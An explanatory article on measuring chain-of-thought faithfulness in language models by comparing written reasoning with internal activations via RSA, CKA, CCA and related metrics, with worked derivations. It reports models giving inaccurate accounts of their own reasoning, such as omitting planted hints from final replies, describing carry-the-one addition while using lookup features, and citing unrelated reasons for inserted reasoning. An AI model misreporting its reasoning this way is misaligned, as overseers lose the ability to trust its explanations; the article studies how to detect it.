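# What similarity metrics can and cannot show about shared structure between explanations and computation

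## What is compared when an explanation is scored against a computation?

Many large language models write out some reasoning before they answer a question, and people read it to find out how the model reached its answer. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also examine the numbers it computed along the way. Several research groups now compare the two and summarize the result as a single similarity or discrepancy score, where high similarity means the same as low discrepancy. They hope the score will show whether the written reasoning is an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. What the score can show depends on what was compared, and papers that sound alike often compare quite different things.

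### Layers, activations and written reasoning

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: the result of an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and the result of a small network that works on that token alone. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, write this as

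$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the attention result and $m$ the other one. These vectors are the model's activations. A 300-token passage in a 32-layer model leaves a grid of 9,600 of them, so anyone who wants to compare "the computation" with something has to choose which ones to use.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Whatever the model writes therefore becomes part of its input, which makes written reasoning useful but also causes much of the difficulty of measuring it.

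A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model works out the hypotenuse (13 cm) and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. By the time it writes "30", the 13 is already in its input, so the written step can help to produce the answer. A model can also answer first and explain afterwards, which researchers call predict-then-explain. That explanation can't affect the answer, but it may still accurately describe what led to it.

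Text written before the answer is not necessarily more accurate than text written after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed single objects from images and asked eight models the same question before and after. When removing an object shifted the answer probabilities a lot, explanations written after the answer mentioned that object more consistently than chains of thought did. The comparison also depends on which text is counted. Reasoning models often produce a long trace and then a short reply, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that the two can differ sharply. Young planted hints in multiple-choice questions, and a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint at a rate of about 87.5% in the traces and about 28.6% in the replies.

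### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Most of the literature takes some version of this definition from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and correct if its statements are true and its steps are valid.

An explanation can be correct and convincing yet play no part in producing the answer. Suppose someone asks a model, "Which city is further north, Rome or New York?" The model writes that Rome lies at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7, and answers "Rome". The latitudes are right and the conclusion follows. But this model always picks the city named first in the question, so if the user reverses the order, it writes the same two latitudes and answers "New York".

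Barez and colleagues recount work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used features that do ordinary addition alongside features resembling a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model generated a description of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The described method is a valid way to add, but the description omitted the lookup-table features.

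An explanation can also be faithful to a wrong calculation. If a model leaves out the hypotenuse, adds only the two legs, and reports doing so, its report is accurate even though its answer is wrong. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) scored faithfulness and correctness separately on questions that need an intermediate fact, such as Ingmar Bergman's name when the question asks for the home country of the director of *Persona*. An explanation counted as faithful if the intermediate name it gave could also be decoded from the model's activations. For the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, explanations of wrong answers passed this test more often (57.6%) than explanations of right ones (48.4%). The test is lenient, since a name can be present in the activations without contributing to the answer. Young also separates faithfulness from correctness. About 6.7% of the answers in the key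 to MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, are wrong, which distorts any measure of accuracy but doesn't affect whether a model acknowledged a hint that changed its answer.

Barez and colleagues do not fully separate faithfulness from correct reasoning. In an earlier version of their paper, they called an explanation faithful only if it was also procedurally correct. The 2026 version requires that the steps be relevant to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that they leave out no important cause. Barez and colleagues say that soundness, meaning valid reasoning, is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, yet they still list it among the jointly necessary criteria. Leaving soundness out of the definition seems better, because otherwise no accurate report of a reasoning mistake could count as faithful.

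Others define faithfulness by what one can do with an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The Rome explanation fails this test when someone swaps the cities. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two definitions. Under the first, based on consistency, a chain is faithful if its steps match the correct ones, so a model that skips its own reasoning can satisfy it every time. The second, stronger definition is based on intervention, and tests whether the solution follows a changed step or goes back to the original question.

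All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) objected in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests establish only that a model's outputs agree with one another, and that an explanation can be consistent with the other outputs and still be false. That objection is a large part of why researchers turned to activations.

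### Three different pairings

Most metrics in this field compare two tables of numbers. Each row describes one item, such as a question or a sentence, and row 7 in one table must describe the same item as row 7 in the other. The columns do not have to correspond for the best-known metrics, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). To interpret a score, one therefore needs to know what the rows represent and where the two tables came from.

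Some studies compare the content of an explanation with features inside the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two tables whose rows are the sentences of a single chain of thought. The first table contains, for each sentence, a vector that summarises a circuit, a subgraph of the model's features that supports a particular output. The second contains the average of the model's layer 15 activations over the words of each sentence. The paper calls the second table the external side because it stands for the displayed reasoning, but this table also consists of activations, so the text enters the score only as the model has processed it.

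*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) works more directly with the words of the chain. It cuts each chain into phases, which serve as the rows, and expresses each phase's internal state and word counts in the same vocabulary-based coordinates. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the curves for the internal state and the text moved more alike in chains labelled faithful, particularly towards the end. The approach relies on this pattern, though its detector uses only the internal states. NeuroFaith also starts from the explanation's words. Its rows are the concepts that the explanation names, and its score is the share of them found inside the model.

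Other studies compare the model's activations while it explains with its activations while it answers. The natural row in this comparison is a question, which the model processes twice. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question outright and then again with their own chain of thought in the input. They translated the activations from both runs into a common list of "concepts" and measured the overlap. They took the activations at the position of the answer, after the chain had ended, so they actually compared answering with a chain to answering without one. The choice of position can change what the result means. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies CKA to "fast" and "slow" thinking in the same model, but only on the tokens of the question. In a model that processes text left to right, those activations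 are computed before any reasoning is generated, so they can reflect an earlier instruction to think slowly but not the thinking itself.

Yeo and colleagues study explanations written after the answer. They corrupt the input, restore one activation at a time, and record how much of the original output comes back. They do this once for the answer and once for the explanation, which gives two maps of which activations mattered. The score is the similarity between these maps, not between the raw activations, and it pairs the maps' values by token and layer.

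A further group of studies compares an intact chain with a corrupted one, so neither table represents the answer or the explanation as such. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed one step of a chain, for example "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. They then applied RSA to the activations from the two versions. The rows are short windows of tokens at the same position, across a batch of problems. High similarity means that the change made little difference inside the model, and Ye and colleagues interpret a high value in later layers as a sign that the written steps had become irrelevant. A high value therefore counts against the explanation here, although it would count in its favour in the work of Shen and colleagues, so readers need to know what was compared before they can interpret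 a similarity score.

### From a low discrepancy to faithful reasoning

Inferring that reasoning is faithful because its discrepancy is low relies on an idea stated by Shen and colleagues, that faithful reasoning should align with the model's computation, while unfaithful reasoning may diverge from it. Even if this is right, it describes what to expect from a faithful chain, and interpreting a low score also requires knowing how often unfaithful chains score low. If 90% of faithful chains and 60% of unfaithful ones score low (the figures are invented), a low score moves even odds of faithfulness only to 3 to 2. The word "may" leaves the second percentage open, and it could be large for several reasons.

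Chance alone will usually give two unrelated sets of vectors a nonzero similarity, and a chain of thought with eight sentences supplies only eight rows to compare. The standard remedy is to break the pairing between the two sets and recompute the score. *Counterfactual Tests* does this for its own behavioural score by shuffling the record of which explanations mentioned the removed object, then drawing 10,000 resamples from the shuffled data to estimate the scores expected when there is no relation.

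A score can beat chance because both sides contain the same words or concern the same topic. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that before a model starts to write, any match between its activations and its later explanation must come from something internal. After it has written, the activations contain the explanation itself, so agreement may be copying. This concern applies to Shen and colleagues' two tables, because both come from the model's processing of the same sentence. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the problem by stating the same abstract rule in two vocabularies with no words in common and then computing CKA between them, so any remaining similarity cannot come from shared wording.

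Even when the match goes beyond wording and both sides carry the same information, they may have reached it differently. A lookup table and a carry-the-one procedure both involve 36, 59 and 95, so a metric that detects those numbers on both sides would report a good match between two different methods of addition. Study design can build in some of this overlap. Wang, Wang and colleagues keep only the questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without its chain. This is a reasonable way to keep a gain in accuracy from confounding the comparison, but it also guarantees that the two runs share an answer.

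Evidence of a shared mechanism is harder to get. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report whether its answer would change without a hint in the question. They copied activations from one run into another, position by position, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the report. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across positions, which is decent evidence that the answer and the report draw on the same parts of the computation. But the correlation was still 0.527 in a comparison model whose reports matched the behaviour of an earlier version of the model better than its own, so a moderate correlation on this test is weak evidence by itself.

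The remaining part of faithfulness is causal use, which similarity scores are least able to measure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. A model that takes the bypass can still write a chain that closely matches its activations, because it has worked out the answer and the chain is about that answer. In the direct-answer experiments, Wang and colleagues tested how well overlap predicts causal effect by removing the shared concepts and recording the drop in the answer's probability. Above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median drop by only 8% over the baseline rate.

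Causal use also means something different for each kind of explanation. For a chain of thought, it means that the answer depends on the written steps. For an explanation written afterwards, it can only mean that the factors it names produced the answer. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models followed reasoning that experimenters had inserted into their traces, but gave unrelated reasons when asked what they had done. Editing a chain also doesn't always show whether the answer depends on its steps. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model's sensitivity to a corrupted chain can come from the answer being spelled out in the chain. In that case, the experiment shows that the model copies the answer, but provides little evidence about whether it uses the earlier steps.

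Neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem for much longer. A brain scanner records activity in small volumes of tissue, and no volume corresponds to a particular unit in an artificial network. But the brain and the network can be given the same list of stimuli. RSA, which Ye and colleagues take from a 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, checks whether the stimuli that produce similar activity in one system also produce similar activity in the other. A circuit and a written sentence also have no units in common, only a shared list of items to compare them on. Neuroscientists have argued for years about what a match on these same metrics reveals about how either system works.

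## How do RSA, CKA and related metrics produce a score?

The idea behind RSA, comparing how items relate to one another within each system, is decades older than the method. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set it out in 1970 in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations*. They argued that a person's internal representation of a square need not be square, but that it should be more closely related to the same person's representation of a rectangle than to their representation of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. On this view, the relations among representations should match the relations among the things they represent, whatever the representations are made of.

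Philosophers later debated the limits of this idea. According to a history appended to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Paul Churchland held that one could compare two people's concepts by comparing positions in their brains' spaces of possible activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, so no two people share such a space. Laakso and Cottrell then trained neural networks of different sizes on the same data and compared only how each network arranged its inputs relative to one another. The arrangements were similar. Churchland considered this a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore disagreed. They replied that one person might place dogs at "small, medium" on dimensions of size and speed, while another might place them at "small, medium" on usefulness and furriness. The positions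 would match even though the two people clearly think of dogs differently.

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) turned the comparison of relations into a general procedure for relating brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. RSA also saves work, because matching units directly usually requires a separate set of experimental data (*Representational geometry*).

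### RSA

RSA starts from two representations, $X$ and $Y$, each with one row per input. For each system the researcher computes the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, which gives the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. A common choice, and the one in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two rows:

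$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

The RDM is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal carry information. The researcher lists those entries for each system and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{vec}_u D^X,\ \mathrm{vec}_u D^Y\big)$$

where $\mathrm{vec}_u$ means "the upper triangle, written out as a list". With $n$ inputs the list has $n(n-1)/2$ entries.

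In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) used this approach on the language models BERT and ELMo. They fed each model 2,368 newspaper sentences (about 2.8 million pairs) and built an RDM for every layer. For each sentence, they correlated its row in one layer's RDM with its row in another's. A low correlation means that the sentence resembles different sentences in the two layers. For BERT's layers 11 and 12, these per-sentence correlations had a correlation of −0.88 with the time people spent looking at each sentence, so the rows matched less closely for sentences that people read more slowly. The method did not require matching individual units in layer 11 to units in layer 12 or to eye movements.

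A small invented example lets us compare the metrics by hand. A model answers two geography questions and two arithmetic questions, and one question of each kind comes with a hint that gives away an answer. System A represents the model's activations as it answers, using two units. The first unit is 1 for geography and −1 for arithmetic, and the second is 1 with a hint and −1 without. The four questions are therefore the points (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). System B represents the explanation and is the same as A except that its second unit is multiplied by $s$. The systems are identical when $s = 1$, and B contains no information about the hint when $s = 0$.

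Correlation distance fails here, because the point (1,1) does not vary across units and so has no defined correlation with anything. Squared Euclidean distance works:

| Pair of questions | Number of pairs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, hint differs | 2 | 4 | $4s^2$ |
| Subject differs, same hint status | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both differ | 2 | 8 | $4 + 4s^2$ |

The Pearson correlation between the two lists of six distances comes out as

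$$\frac{1+s^2}{2\sqrt{1-s^2+s^4}}$$

which is 1 at $s = 1$, 0.508 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.500 at $s = 0$. Shrinking the hint to a tenth of its original size costs almost half the score, and deleting it altogether costs less than another 0.01.

Many neuroscientists use a rank correlation instead. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes Spearman's as the traditional choice. *MVPA 8*, a set of training slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends rank correlation by default because a dissimilarity of 4 does not necessarily represent twice as large a difference as a dissimilarity of 2. In the example, Spearman's correlation is 0.866 for every $s$ between 0 and 1 and drops to 0.5 at exactly $s = 0$. It is not a reliable solution to the problem of the faint hint, because at $s = 0.1$ it depends on distinguishing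 a distance of 4.04 from a distance of 4, and a little noise in the activations would scramble that ordering.

### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to this field to study whether networks trained from different random starting points learn similar things. Like RSA, CKA compares relations among inputs, but it uses similarities instead of dissimilarities. The linear version has three steps.

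First, compute the inner product of every pair of rows in each system, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Second, centre both matrices so that their rows and columns sum to zero. This means multiplying on each side by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and it has the same effect as subtracting each unit's average from its column before starting. Third, treat the two centred matrices as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them:

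$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(HKH\,HLH)}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the second expression assumes that the columns already have mean zero. The second expression takes less computation when there are more inputs than units. It also shows that CKA adds up the squared inner products between every unit in one system and every unit in the other.

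The example's columns already have mean zero. $X^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 4, $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and $4s^2$, and $Y^\top X$ has 4 and $4s$. Substituting them gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1+s^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+s^4}}$$

or 0.714 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.707 at $s = 0$. The hint enters the numerator as $s^2$, so a hint at a tenth of its original amplitude contributes a hundredth as much as the subject does. Kornblith and colleagues make the general point about distances: they depend mainly on a representation's largest principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most. They regard this as an advantage, because networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on those directions. In their experiments CKA reliably matched corresponding layers across such networks, and earlier metrics did not.

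Amplitude can also change without any change in what a system encodes. If we add an exact copy of the first unit to System A, the new system encodes the same information, but its CKA with the original is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.949. With ten copies of that unit in total, CKA falls to 0.774. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that, in general, scaling or duplicating features changes their weights in linear CKA. Two systems can therefore compute the same thing from the same features and still score below 1.

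Nonlinear versions of CKA replace the inner product with another similarity measure, called a kernel. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. When the bandwidth $\sigma$ is small, the score mostly reflects close neighbours (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and got results close to linear CKA's in most experiments.

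### How RSA and CKA are related

Because RSA came from neuroscience and CKA from machine learning, people often treat them as separate methods. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. The derivation is short. A squared Euclidean distance is made of inner products:

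$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column. Centring removes both, which leaves $HDH = -2HKH$. The factor of −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine, so the cosine between two centred matrices of squared distances is exactly linear CKA.

The usual forms of RSA skip this centring, and the difference can be large. In the example at $s = 0$, the same distances give a Pearson RSA of 0.500, a CKA of 0.707, and a cosine of 0.866 between the raw distance matrices. Pearson RSA subtracts only an overall mean and leaves out the diagonal, while CKA subtracts row and column means and keeps the diagonal. Every row in this example has the same mean, so the whole gap between Pearson RSA and CKA comes from the diagonal.

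Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives a further reason to centre. With three inputs in two dimensions, the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3, even when CKA is zero. For example, suppose inputs 1 and 2 coincide in the first system and input 3 sits apart from them, while in the second system 1 and 2 sit at opposite ends of a line and 3 is halfway between. The squared distances for pairs 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3 are (0, 1, 1) in the first system and (4, 1, 1) in the second, which give an uncentred cosine of 1/3, a CKA of 0 and a Pearson RSA of −1. Readers need to know which calculation produced a similarity score of 0.33 or −1, since Pearson RSA can be negative but CKA and the cosine between raw distances cannot.

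The choice of metric often matters less on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* measured how closely patches of human cortex agreed across people who viewed the same photographs, and how well those patches matched vision and language models. Replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's in the RSA gave nearly the same pattern across patches, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two. The CKA results correlated with the Pearson RSA results at 0.91, but CKA gave relatively higher values in lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which responds to objects and bodies, and lower ones in early visual cortex. The paper attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components, which also makes the hint nearly vanish in the example.

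### Regression, CCA and Procrustes

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most metrics into two families. Metrics in the first fit a mapping between the units of the two systems and measure how well it works. RSA and CKA belong to the second.

Linear regression is the simplest metric. It predicts each unit of $X$ from a weighted sum of the units of $Y$ and reports the share of variance explained, $R^2$. The result depends on the direction of prediction. In the example, predicting B from A gives an $R^2$ of 1 for any $s$. Predicting A from B also gives 1 for every $s$ above 0, because regression can scale a weak signal back up to full size. At $s = 0$, it gives 0.5.

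Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two systems alike. It looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s units and a weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

CCA then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, up to the number of units in the smaller system. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Because the weights can be any size, the units' amplitude doesn't affect the score. In the example, both canonical correlations are 1 for every $s$ above 0, even one millionth. At $s = 0$ the second unit of B is dead, and the score depends on how the analyst treats it. Counting the missing second correlation as zero gives an average of 0.5. Dropping the dead unit first leaves a single correlation of 1, so CCA gives a perfect score to an explanation that contains no trace of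 the hint.

Ignoring amplitude also prevents CCA from distinguishing some representations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if two representations each have as many independent units as there are inputs, any metric that, like CCA, is invariant to invertible linear maps gives them the same score against a third. A layer with thousands of units easily meets this condition when the inputs are the eight sentences of a chain of thought. A common remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each system to the principal components that explain a fixed share of its variance, usually 99%. At $s = 0.1$ the subject alone explains 99.01% of B's variance, so SVCCA discards the hint before the comparison.

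Procrustes distance allows less freedom. It rotates one system, or reflects it, to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures what distance remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the example the distance is simply $2(1-s)$. To remove the effect of overall size, one can centre both systems, scale them to unit norm and report the cosine after the best rotation:

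$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F} = \frac{1+s}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

Procrustes gives 0.774 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.707 at $s = 0$. This difference is about nine times CKA's because Procrustes sums the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which are 4 and $4s$, while CKA sums their squares.

Williams and colleagues favour Procrustes for a different reason. The angle whose cosine appears above is a distance in the strict sense. It obeys the triangle inequality, which means that if two systems are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. CCA, RSA and CKA in their usual forms don't guarantee this, which is a problem when clustering many systems by their scores. Williams and colleagues also connect Procrustes to CCA through a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from 1 to 0. As $\alpha$ falls, the method increasingly equalises the variance of different directions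 before rotating, and at 0 the cosine becomes the average canonical correlation. The analyst can therefore set $\alpha$ to choose how much weight faint features get.

### Shared neighbours and soft matchings

Another approach keeps only the question of which inputs are closest to which. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, use "mutual nearest neighbours" for pairs that cross from one system to the other: $x_i$ and $y_j$ form a pair if each is among the other's $k$ nearest. That requires a distance between a row of $X$ and a row of $Y$, so both systems must have the same coordinates. When they do not, researchers use mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$ they list its $k$ nearest neighbours within each system, $U_i$ in $X$ and $V_i$ in $Y$, and average the shared fraction:

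$$m_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \lvert U_i \cap V_i\rvert$$

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a variant called k-NN Jaccard similarity, which divides by the number of inputs that appear in either list. In the example with $k = 2$, each question's two nearest neighbours are the ones that differ from it in a single respect. This holds in both systems for every $s$ above 0, so the overlap is 1. At $s = 0$, B has ties, and breaking them at random gives an average overlap of 0.75. As with Spearman's correlation, a small amount of noise would make a faint hint harder to distinguish from a missing one.

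All these metrics apart from the cross-system pairs take for granted that row 7 in one system and row 7 in the other are the same item. Gromov-Wasserstein distance drops that assumption and finds the correspondence itself. Let $C^X$ and $C^Y$ hold the distances within each system. A soft matching $T$ is a table of non-negative weights in which $T_{ij}$ is the share of item $i$ assigned to item $j$. Its row sums and column sums are fixed so that every item gets its due weight, usually $1/n$. The distance is the cost of the best such table:

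$$\mathrm{GW}(C^X,C^Y) = \min_T \sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(C^X_{ik} - C^Y_{jl}\big)^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}$$

Each term compares the distance between items $i$ and $k$ in one system with the distance between their matched items $j$ and $l$ in the other. The two systems can have different numbers of items. With squared distances, the example's score is $8(1-s^2)^2$, which is 7.84 at $s = 0.1$ and 8 at $s = 0$, so the faint hint again makes little difference.

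Because Gromov-Wasserstein distance chooses its own matching, it can miss differences in how two systems treat the same question. When $s = 1$, the systems are identical. If we then swap the rows of the two geography questions in B, B treats the geography question with a hint as the one without, and vice versa, while its other rows stay the same. Pearson RSA falls to −0.5 and CKA to 0.5, but Gromov-Wasserstein distance stays at 0 because the best matching undoes the swap.

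Fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance limits this freedom by adding a cost for matching items whose contents differ. It suits graphs, including a reasoning trace drawn as steps with links between them:

$$\mathrm{FGW} = \min_T\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,T_{ij} + \alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(C^X_{ik} - C^Y_{jl}\big)^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}$$

$M_{ij}$ is the distance between the features of node $i$ in one graph and node $j$ in the other, and $C$ now describes the edges. At $\alpha = 1$ only the edges count, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the nodes do. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the setting in Procrustes. Computing $M$ requires node features in a common space, so FGW brings back part of the correspondence problem that Shepard and Chipman's idea was meant to avoid. An analyst who compares a sentence with a circuit must first translate both into shared coordinates, and a poor translation will change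 the score.

### What each metric ignores

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls a metric invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either system leaves the score unchanged. Such a metric cannot distinguish two systems that differ only by that transformation. The paper lists the invariances of dozens of metrics, and the table below uses its entries where they exist and the formulas above otherwise. A monotone change replaces every distance with an increasing function of itself, such as its square.

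| Metric | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Monotone change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, correlation distance, Pearson | No | Yes | No | No |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | No | No |
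| Procrustes, centred and normalised | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, Euclidean distance | Yes | No | No | No |
| FGW, with node features | No | No | No | No |

RSA's entry under rotation changes with the dissimilarity. Correlation distance subtracts each input's average across units, and a rotation changes that average.

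Linear CKA, CCA and Procrustes are invariant to rotation, which is probably harmless for a layer whose units have no particular meaning. If System A is rotated by 45 degrees, the four questions move to $(\sqrt2,0)$, $(0,\sqrt2)$, $(0,-\sqrt2)$ and $(-\sqrt2,0)$. No single unit now tracks the hint, but all three metrics still give a perfect match with the original. Klabunde and colleagues note that treating such systems as equivalent makes no sense when the axes have meanings of their own, as in word vectors whose axes run from "dark" to "bright". The features in a circuit are axes of this kind, because researchers chose each one for what it stands for.

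The scores for the example differ mainly in how they treat the faint hint:

| Metric | $s=1$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.1$ | $s=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson RSA, squared distances | 1 | 0.693 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Spearman RSA | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.500 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| Normalised Procrustes | 1 | 0.949 | 0.774 | 0.707 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

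The next layer of a network can fully recover a hint at $s = 0.1$ by multiplying it by ten, but no later layer can recover one at $s = 0$. Linear CKA and Pearson RSA give these two cases almost the same score. CCA, by contrast, gives the hint full credit even at $s = 0.000001$, where measurement noise or rounding would swamp it in any real system. Kornblith and colleagues also object to ignoring amplitude, arguing that it affects how networks learn.

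The first problem seems more serious when an explanation may have left something out. If a detector used 1 − CKA as its discrepancy score, it would give 0.286 to the explanation that retains the hint faintly and 0.293 to the one that omits it. A researcher who suspects the hint could instead use regression to predict it from System B, which gives an $R^2$ of 1 when the hint is retained and 0 when it is omitted. But that requires knowing in advance which feature might be missing, and much of the appeal of a general similarity score is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

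## What does a high or low score imply about function?

A similarity score can support at least three conclusions, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. Two systems may hold the same decodable information, so that a simple readout can recover the same things from either. They may compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. Or they may share a mechanism, reaching their outputs through corresponding intermediate steps.

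Two systems can hold the same information but compute different functions, as when two models both encode a hint but only one uses it to answer. They can also compute the same function by different mechanisms, as a lookup table and a carry-the-one procedure do for addition. How different two mechanisms are depends on how much detail the description includes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, groups circuits together if the same simplified causal graph explains them all.

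Testing for a shared mechanism requires an intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an approach in which researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its intermediate variables to part of a network's activations. They then change a variable and the matching activations together, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) classes RSA and CKA as correlational methods. Both compare activations without changing them, so even a perfect score on either does not establish a shared mechanism.

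### What a linear readout could recover

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected the common metrics to decodable information. A linear readout predicts a target from a weighted sum of a system's units. The target $z$ gives one number per input, such as 1 for questions with a hint and −1 for the rest. For $n$ inputs and a centred representation $X$, the best weights $w$ maximise

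$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xw - \frac{1}{2}\,w^\top G(X)\,w$$

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the choice of $G$ determines what it penalises. The best readout predicts $K_Xz$, where $K_X = \frac{1}{n}XG(X)^{-1}X^\top$, and the best readout of the other system predicts $K_Yz$. The inner product of the two predictions measures their agreement. Averaging over random targets, with unit variance and no correlation between inputs, gives

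$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top K_XK_Yz\big] = \mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix, the penalty is on large weights, and normalising the average gives linear CKA. If $G$ is the covariance matrix of $X$, the penalty is on large predictions, and the result is the average squared canonical correlation, one of the usual CCA scores. The faint hint in the four-question example nearly vanished from CKA but not from CCA because recovering it at full strength takes large weights, which only CKA penalises.

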